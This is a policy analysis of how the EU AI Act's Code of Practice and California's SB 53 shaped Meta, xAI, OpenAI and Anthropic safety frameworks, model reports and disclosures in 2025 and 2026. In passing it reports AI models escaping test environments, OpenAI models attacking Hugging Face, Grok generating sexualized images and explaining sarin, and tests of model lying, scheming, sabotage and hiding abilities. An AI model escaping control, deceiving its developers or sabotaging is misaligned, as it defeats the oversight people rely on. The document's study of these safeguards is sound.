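Meta's new framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is stricter than the old one in some ways and looser in others. Under the old version, a model's risk level depended mainly on whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now it is enough that the model would "substantially contribute" to one, so a model should reach the "high" or "critical" level sooner. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it tests for. But the instruction for critical risk went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the instruction for high risk went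 from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Some of this is relabelling, because the old framework already allowed for safeguards that would bring a high-risk model down to moderate. Still, removing "Stop" from the policy makes Meta less likely to halt development of a critical-risk model.

The new framework is also much more specific about tests. For example, a model that solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category of a simple hacking test, with ten attempts at each, counts as moderate risk or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category is provisionally high risk until it has been tested on more realistic attacks. For models above moderate risk on biological weapons, Meta's illustrative standard is a safe response to at least 80% of dangerous requests, or 40% when testers use common tricks to get around refusals. The 40% figure is low, but outsiders can see it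 and object to it, which they couldn't do with the vaguer language in many earlier policies.

Much of the new material follows California's law more closely than Europe's. Meta set its computing threshold at 10^26 operations, as in SB 53, rather than the EU's 10^25. It promised to send "relevant authorities" summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, as SB 53 requires. Its planned whistleblower channel covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53. Meta's framework has no category for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. Radiological and nuclear weapons, which belong to another of the four, appear only as subjects for further research.

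The timing is less conclusive than the wording. SB 53 took effect on 1 January, and Meta revised its framework three months later, just before a product launch. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a framework written for SB 53, though it described most of the contents as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. Meta may have had less reason to hurry, because its largest training run of disclosed size, for Llama 3.1, used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. Muse Spark may not have passed the threshold either, since Meta described the model as small and fast by design. New management could also explain the revision, since the division that built Muse Spark was less than a year old and may have wanted its own rules.

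Meta published reports regularly after that. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which rated the remaining risk acceptable, is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. SB 53 requires publication at or before deployment, as the law firm Steptoe explains, but this version may be a revision, because Meta had already referred readers to a report on launch day. In June, Meta published the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version of the model that coordinates several AI agents to work on hard problems. Meta could not rule out that this version would pose high chemical and biological risk without safeguards.

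Meta published its report on Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, the day it released the model. Meta (2026) rated the model high risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and moderate or lower after them. The framework's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" therefore became relevant within about three months.

The documents that appeared only after SB 53 took effect are thus the full risk reports on flagship models, the promise to publish one for every frontier release, the promised reports on internal use and the whistleblower protocol. The AI Act's duties also bound Meta by then, but they produce mostly confidential paperwork, so Meta could have sent Brussels a great deal that nobody else has seen. The published documents are therefore not enough to conclude that California's law worked and Europe's did not. Within a year of refusing to sign the voluntary Code,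 Meta was publishing much of what the signatories publish, in a form that suited SB 53, which was mandatory. This suggests that a missing signature is a poor guide to whether a company will produce safety documents.

Meta's disclosure of an incident in summer 2026 is harder to explain as a response to legal threats. Days after OpenAI revealed in late July that two of its models had escaped a test environment, Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting duty, so California did not require Meta to disclose its own. Meta probably followed OpenAI's example because a company that stays quiet while its rivals disclose looks much worse if the story comes out later.

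### From open to closed weights

Meta had long been the leading American advocate of open weights, which let anyone download a model and run or modify it. The Decoder reported that Muse Spark was Meta's first frontier model without open weights. Closing the weights makes a model easier to control, because the developer can monitor use and withdraw the model, and users cannot remove its safeguards.

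Meta continued to release some open models. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under a permissive licence (Hugging Face, 2026). In October it released Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and agents, but kept its most capable model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

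European law gave Meta little reason either to publish or to withhold the weights of its best models. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) says the decision on Muse Wonder's weights determines Meta's duties under the AI Act, because genuinely open models are exempt from some documentation requirements. But *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) had explained a month earlier that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. If Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta claims, it almost certainly belongs in that class, and publishing the weights would not reduce Meta's duties. Meta more likely kept the weights closed for the reasons Wang gave and to make money, since it now sells access to its models.

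### What Meta kept out of Europe

Meta began withholding AI products from Europe before the Code. Its licences for the Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4 gave no rights to companies or individuals based in the EU, although Europeans could use products that others built with those models. CGTN (2026) reported that Muse Spark was available only in the United States at launch.

The Muse agent, a personal assistant that can browse the web, manage email and make bookings, came to Europe faster. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), and it reached Britain in November. Vegvari's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (2026) reported on 7 December that the EU rollout had begun. Meta had not confirmed which European countries it fully supported or whether the agent would work with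 WhatsApp throughout the EU, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026).

A three-month delay is modest, and the AI Act may not be the cause. Privacy law restricts how Meta uses Europeans' data, and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, limits how Meta can tie its services together. Regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion under the privacy law in 2023 and €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. Meta's earlier decisions to hold back models had more to do with privacy than with catastrophic risk.

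Withholding products from Europe had the side effect of reducing Meta's legal risk. Llama 4 was old enough to qualify for the Act's later deadline of August 2027. Meta initially released Muse Spark only in the United States, so it had no new flagship model in Europe for at least the first eight months after its refusal. Very little of its nominal exposure of nearly $5 billion was therefore at risk in the short term.

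### Why Meta refused

The refusal may have been a bargaining move. Kaplan announced it when EU member states had yet to approve the Code, and he cited a petition for delay. He also had the US government's support. Vice President JD Vance had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" in Paris that February, as Jackson recalls. If enough large developers had refused, the Commission might have softened the Code or postponed the duties, which would have reduced p × C for everyone. But a company that was only bargaining would probably have given in once the rules were certain, as Google and Mistral did. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left the general-purpose duties on schedule, and Meta still did not sign. Bargaining therefore explains the refusal's public tone better than its persistence.

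Meta may instead have expected weak enforcement, because no fine was possible for a year and the AI Office had few staff. Its refusal can be explained without that belief, though. If refusing to sign raised Meta's chance of a maximum fine by one percentage point, an invented figure, the expected cost would be about $50 million. That is small next to the $14 billion Meta had just paid for a stake in the data company Scale AI, largely to recruit Wang, so even a small dislike of the Code's terms would justify refusing. Given its history of European fines, Meta probably did expect some enforcement.

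Meta's objection to the Code's terms deserves more weight than most corporate complaints. The safety chapter did go beyond industry practice, as CSET had judged, and Meta signed the labelling code, so it does not reject every European code on principle. But companies could sign individual chapters, and xAI signed only the one on safety. Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its only problem. Either it objected to the safety chapter too, or it wanted a total refusal for political effect.

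Meta also had less to gain from signing than Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had European business customers to reassure. In 2025 Meta gave its models away and earned its money from advertisers, who had no particular reason to care about the Code. Its refusal therefore fits the view that customers drive developers' safety conduct at least as well as the view that regulation does. Meta now sells model access to developers, so the customer explanation can be tested. If it is right and European businesses become important customers for Meta, the company's resistance to signing should weaken even if the threat of fines stays the same.

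Meta probably refused because it disliked the terms, had few AI customers to reassure and faced few immediate consequences for refusing. Its later reports suggest that it continued its safety work but avoided some specific commitments, such as the Code's rules on outside testing. Under its own framework, Meta decides when it is "appropriate" to involve outside experts.

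## xAI's partial signature

xAI signed the EU Code's safety chapter and refused the other two. Its founder, Elon Musk, has warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, and in 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill that the governor vetoed. If a specific commitment on safety produces safety work, it ought to do so at a company that picked out that commitment and rejected the rest. xAI had also published very little about safety before it signed, so an improvement should be easy to see.

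### What xAI signed and what it left out

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the chapter because it "supports AI safety", according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). In the same statement, which The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, xAI called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach".

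The AI Act's duties on documentation, copyright and training-data summaries still apply to xAI. A full signatory can fill in the Code's standard documentation form and follow its five copyright measures. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), one of these measures is to detect and respect the notices that website owners use to keep their work out of training data. The European Commission expects xAI to show compliance by "alternative adequate means", so xAI must design its own methods and persuade the AI Office that they are good enough. xAI has until August 2027 to comply for Grok 4, but its newer models were released too late to qualify for that deadline.

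### From a draft to a first model report

xAI made the Seoul pledge in May 2024 and had a draft framework by February 2025. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025) covered only future models "not currently in development", so it did not restrict any version of Grok that existed or was in training. xAI gave only example limits for test scores, such as 30% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. (Grok 4 later scored 43%.) It planned to publish an updated version within three months.

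xAI missed that deadline, 10 May, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025). On 9 July it released Grok 4, its new flagship, with no model report. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI said it had evaluated the model internally. Grok had posted antisemitic messages on X the day before the launch. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI that month.

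xAI published a final framework and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, about three weeks after it announced its signature and six weeks after the model's release. The *xAI Risk Management Framework* (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. In one MASK question, a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant must say whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Testers compare its reply with what it says when asked neutrally.

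AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) argues that MASK is nearly irrelevant to the risk of losing control of an AI, because it measures whether a model will lie when instructed to. A model with hidden goals could behave honestly throughout the test. This criticism is right, and a 50% limit would be lax even for a relevant test.

xAI broke the limit about a week later. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, and explained that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The violation became more widely known through The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025). The limit may never have been firm, since xAI had written in its February draft that a release's benefits might outweigh the risk shown by one benchmark.

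xAI's August report also described filters against requests for help with chemical weapons, but AI Lab Watch found days later that Grok 4 would still explain how to make sarin, a nerve agent. By early September it would not. This was a real improvement within about five weeks of signing, although it came after outsiders had tested the claim. xAI published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on 17 November, the day it launched the model. The card lists filters for biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material.

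### Suing California while complying with SB 53

xAI took opposite approaches to two California laws at the end of 2025. On 29 December it sued the state over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. The next day it updated its safety framework to comply with SB 53.

In its 55-page complaint, xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. xAI argued that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking trade secrets and the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

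The suit did not stop the law from taking effect on 1 January, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, leaving the constitutional questions open. xAI has complied in very general terms. It disclosed that it trains Grok on "publicly available Internet data", data from third parties, users and contractors, and data it generates itself, totaling between trillions and tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). If California accepts such a vague summary, xAI will have to disclose little even if it loses the case.

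xAI tried to reduce p × C with this suit and with its later one against Colorado. Neither law concerned catastrophic risk, so the suits show that xAI will fight regulation but provide little evidence about its safety effort.

The *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) made only light changes to the August safety framework. It adopted California's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, whereas xAI's earlier definition started at 100 deaths. It also added audits and, before staff use a model widely, a review of whether the model might evade oversight. Both numerical limits stayed the same.

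xAI's choices in Brussels and Sacramento follow the same pattern. It accepted safety rules, under which it sets its own limits, and resisted rules about training data, which could expose trade secrets or help copyright holders sue. So its willingness to sign the safety chapter may partly reflect how little the chapter threatened to cost.

### The image scandal

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

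xAI had plenty of warning. A TechCrunch article from May 2025, quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*, had already mentioned a report that Grok would undress photos of women on request.

Regulators turned to laws on online platforms, privacy and sexual abuse:

- In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal content.
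- California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later, citing state laws on intimate images and child sexual abuse material.
- The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, its law for online platforms, to examine whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features. Fines under that law can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models.
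- Ireland's data protection regulator opened an investigation in February under EU privacy law.
- French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation that they had widened in early January to include sexual deepfakes.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok altogether.

SB 53 was of little use here because it covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU Code's four compulsory risks do not include sexual images either. Signatories must consider other risks to fundamental rights, but the AI Office could not fine anyone until August. xAI could therefore have fully kept its main safety commitments and still caused this scandal.

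X limited image generation on its platform to paying users on 9 January. Five days later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but journalists could still get such images from Grok in early February. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" on 22 January after testing the app, the website and the X account.

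xAI had left the problem alone for about eight months and then acted within about two weeks of the outcry. The first restriction came before the British, Californian, EU and Irish investigations opened. But French prosecutors had already widened theirs, Ofcom had demanded an explanation, and the Commission had ordered X to keep its documents. Advertisers and users were also watching, so legal pressure was only one likely cause.

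### Model reports after SB 53

xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026 and now also calls itself SpaceXAI. On its *Trust & Safety* page it promises detailed model reports for each of its frontier models. It has mostly kept that promise, but not always on time. The dates below are those of the reports themselves, and xAI may have posted earlier versions of some.

| Model | Release | Report | Delay |
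|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

Grok 4.20's report looks late under SB 53, which requires one by the time of deployment. The model came out in February, according to an unofficial guide, *Grok 4.20 review 2026* (2026), and xAI wrote in its April report that the model was already available to the public. xAI called the February version a beta, and SB 53 exempts models shared mainly for evaluation, but that exemption seems a poor fit for a product open to paying consumers.

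Whether or not it was late, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was xAI's most thorough public safety report up to then. xAI gave outside testers an early version of the model so they could look for deception and scheming. The company also measured manipulation and ran an automated audit of the model's behavior in staged situations, such as one that revealed its operator's plan to flood a village.

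The results were mixed. Grok 4.20 lied 27% of the time on MASK, compared with 43% for Grok 4, and was less likely to sabotage its users. But it carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, a test of AI agents, compared with the 14% that AI Lab Watch cites for Grok 4. When its instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributed this increase to the model's improved ability to follow instructions.

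xAI rewrote its framework on 30 June 2026. This time the model was plainly the EU Code. In the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company says it takes terminology from the safety chapter, adopts its four compulsory risks, and follows its sequence of identifying, analysing and accepting or rejecting risks. It added insiders and state-sponsored attackers to the threats its security must address. It did not mention California's law.

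The new framework is more comprehensive, but outsiders can no longer use it to check whether xAI has broken its own rules, because xAI removed both numerical limits. xAI refers to "risk tiers" without defining them. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds", but the public framework doesn't contain any. The AI Office may have a version with numbers, but no one else could now detect a violation like the one AI Lab Watch caught in 2025.

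*SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and xAI dated the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) six days later. Grok 4.6's report was on time, although xAI corrected several safety results five days afterwards. The reports also became narrower. Grok 4.6's report has about twice as many pages on the model's abilities as on safety. Unlike Grok 4.20's report, it has no manipulation test or sabotage audit, even though manipulation and loss of control are two of the Code's compulsory risks.

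xAI had outside evaluators test Grok 4.6's hacking abilities without its usual safeguards. The model complied with 0.04% of standard attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, down from 0.73% for Grok 4.5, but its compliance on StrongREJECT, a similar test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 1.9%, which cannot be compared with the old 50% limit because xAI had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying.

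xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September with further safety upgrades, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

### What moved xAI

The Code probably helped prompt xAI to publish a framework and its first model report in August 2025. Public criticism alone had not been enough in May, when xAI missed its own deadline, but both documents appeared within three weeks of its announcement that it would sign the Code. SB 53 was not yet law. However, criticism was much stronger in July than in May, so the timing does not show how much of the change was due to the signature. The August framework also did not follow the Code closely, since it left out manipulation.

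The cause of the December framework is easier to identify. xAI named California's SB 53 in it, finished it two days before the law took effect, and had no major launch that week. The law clearly caused the revision, but the revision changed little, and xAI's next major report came out longer after release than any of its others. If SB 53 taking effect had made xAI more careful, that report should have been on time.

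The June 2026 revision came a month before the Commission could issue fines, which fits the regulatory-threat hypothesis well. It also came eight days before Grok 4.5 and during the new federal pressure on developers, but neither explains why xAI borrowed the Code's vocabulary. SpaceX's purchase of xAI may also have strengthened the threat, because a fine based on the whole group's turnover would be much larger than one based on xAI's alone.

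Customers are a plausible reason for xAI's fuller reports in 2026. xAI first offered Grok 4.5 and 4.6 to developers and businesses, and it said both reports were mainly meant to describe what the models could do. The interests of business customers would explain the long sections on coding and office work better than pressure from the AI Office would. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4.3 through its cloud service, ran its own safety evaluations of that model.

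xAI's clearest changes in behavior, as opposed to paperwork, were the chemical weapons filters of 2025 and the image restrictions of January 2026. Both followed public evidence that Grok was doing something specific and harmful. The Code may have contributed to the filters, but it had little to do with the image restrictions, where the immediate legal threats came from platform and sexual abuse laws.

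## California's SB 53 and the safety frameworks written for it

Meta and xAI both rewrote their safety frameworks in ways that fit SB 53, which is good evidence that the law can make a company publish a framework. It is harder to establish whether the law makes a company more careful, because each company writes the rules that the law then requires it to follow.

### What the law requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts as a large one if its annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

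A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the point at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. It must also cover models that staff use inside the company, and the risk that such a model evades human oversight.

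These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The harm must come from a single incident and exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, whereas the EU Code generally requires outside testing.

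Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use of its models. Cal OES collects the summaries through a portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. The confidentiality matters because companies often use their strongest models for some time before selling them. In December 2026 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed three unreleased models from August, September and November by publishing a chart that included them, and the last was well ahead of anything it had on sale, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

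The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 bars a company from punishing a protected employee for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

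But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists contractors as protected, but the final text leaves them out, so an outside tester who discovers a problem has no protection under this part of the law. The headline of Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, goes too far, since the burden of proof on employers is a real advantage for the employees who qualify, who are also the most likely to know about a breach.

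Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and a far smaller share for the companies in this comparison. The AI Act's maximum fine for any company that large is at least €15 million.

### What the late amendments removed

SB 53 was already a retreat from SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, hire auditors every year and withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rewriting SB 53 based on their recommendations.

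The bill shrank again before the final votes. An analysis for a hearing on 11 September, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that lawmakers had made to satisfy opponents. The most important were these:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
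| Models covered | Some below the computing threshold | Only those above 10^26 operations |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Disclosed to the public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Included contractors | Certain employees only |
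| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after a state department's advice |

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In the p × C model, lowering the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million cuts the expected penalty by 90% without changing anything about AI. If a company saw a hypothetical 10% chance of paying the maximum once, its expected cost would fall from $1 million to $100,000, which is less than one safety researcher's salary.

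Trade groups still thought the bill was too harsh. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that lawmakers should focus on a model's risks rather than its developer's size, and this argument seemed stronger a year later.

### A standard the company sets

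SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the committee. A company must say whether and how it manages catastrophic risks, and the state can then hold it to what it said. A developer that promised never to release a model that gives substantial help with biological weapons would therefore take on more legal risk than one that promised only to consider the matter carefully.

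This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. A company can be caught breaking a numerical limit, as xAI was with its coding model in 2025. Since 1 January 2026, a similar breach could bring a fine if the model is large enough to be covered by the law. xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, though it may have had other reasons. Meta added detailed test thresholds in April 2026, so the law does not push every company toward vagueness, but it does not reward companies for being specific either.

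A large developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law sets no test for the justification and does not require approval. On its face, it lets a company apply a looser rule for up to 30 days before publishing it.

Defenders of this design argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical standards. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that the law lets companies design their own practices because they hold much of the expertise, and lets government bodies check their claims. The disclosures are supposed to give lawmakers evidence for better rules later. This approach is reasonable given the uncertainty, provided that someone checks the companies' claims.

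*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the statute supports its claim. Amendments deleted the regular audits that were the earlier bill's main means of verification. The state can still investigate a company it suspects, but it has no routine process for finding grounds for suspicion.

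### The frameworks before and after 1 January 2026

The main developers had frameworks long before SB 53. In the common design described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer specifies in advance which abilities would create intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, tests for them, and ties the results to decisions about development and release. In SB 53, the legislature called such frameworks an established industry practice but found some companies' reporting inconsistent or insufficient. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting the bill, which the committee reproduces, that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many rivals already followed.

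Anthropic made the clearest change. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had set out the safeguards it would need as its models grew more capable. In December 2025 it added a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models, loss of control, the security of model weights and incident response. The older policy had listed cyberattacks only as a subject for further investigation, so covering them was new. Anthropic said the rest mostly restated existing practice.

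Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of best practice, even where it went beyond the law or differed from it. The company could therefore keep ambitious goals in that policy and risk fines only over its separate compliance document. This may be good for safety if it lets a company set ambitious goals without fear of a lawsuit. However, readers have to consult the compliance document to learn what Anthropic must do in California, and the company can abandon its more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

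OpenAI's main safety document was its Preparedness Framework, which it had rewritten in April 2025. That version already set "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and described the safeguards each level required. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. If a company adopts such a document as its SB 53 framework, it can use the exception as written and still comply with the framework.

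Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The revision addressed models that might resist being shut down, and extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Both additions match subjects in SB 53, which California's legislature had already passed. But the revision is hard to credit to California, because the EU Code covered similar subjects and its duties had already begun.

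The documents companies wrote specifically for SB 53 dealt largely with procedure and kept the central idea of tying safeguards to dangerous abilities. Like xAI's December revision, Anthropic's compliance document still fits the prediction that effort clusters around enforcement dates, since it did not accompany a major model launch. But the effort in both documents was mostly legal drafting. The stronger argument for the law is that companies will find it harder to stop publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic warned in its letter that without SB 53, competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

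### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of whether a developer could be held to its own safety framework came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "High" risk for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

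The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered a further requirement in OpenAI's framework for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release and had therefore broken SB 53.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read its framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. From its tests and the assessment of its internal safety advisers, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intention in the safety report it published with the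 model.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Second, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

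A court would have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI's sincerity might protect it from the charge of making a misleading statement, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. If the "clarification" in OpenAI's safety report narrowed the requirement, it was a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework with a justification. If it only explained what the text had always meant, no new framework was necessary.

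The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine or ruling over the release is publicly known. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026 after a much more serious event, in which the company's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

The allegation shows that SB 53 gives outsiders a legal argument that critics lacked when xAI broke its own limit in 2025. The episode provides no evidence that the law made OpenAI test more or wait longer before releasing the model. OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by writing the exception clearly before the release, which would have reduced its legal risk without making the model safer. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose a plan, be honest about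 it and not violate it.

OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a more consequential policy change that month. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised since 2023 to pause training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough by its own standards. It dropped that unilateral commitment from the version published on 24 February 2026.

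Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop if rivals kept going. The company argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that tests for dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, and that one company probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards in its old policy without government help.

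Anthropic replaced the old promise with a policy that separated steps it would take alone from steps it thought the whole industry should take. It committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of safety goals. It still said it would delay development in some circumstances, mainly if it was ahead of other developers and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

Critics answered that a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and that it offers little protection in that situation if a company can drop it because competitors are close behind. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the added transparency but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that triggers an alarm. Anthropic's own account of its tests supports his concern, because the results were unclear, and unclear results make such a gradual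 build-up more likely.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing the promise, because the promise was in its voluntary policy and the company had named a different document as its compliance framework. Even if the promise had been in that framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version with a justification. The ban on false statements would not have prevented this either, because changing a promise openly is not deception. The EU Code also does not require signatories to keep voluntary promises that are stricter than the Code.

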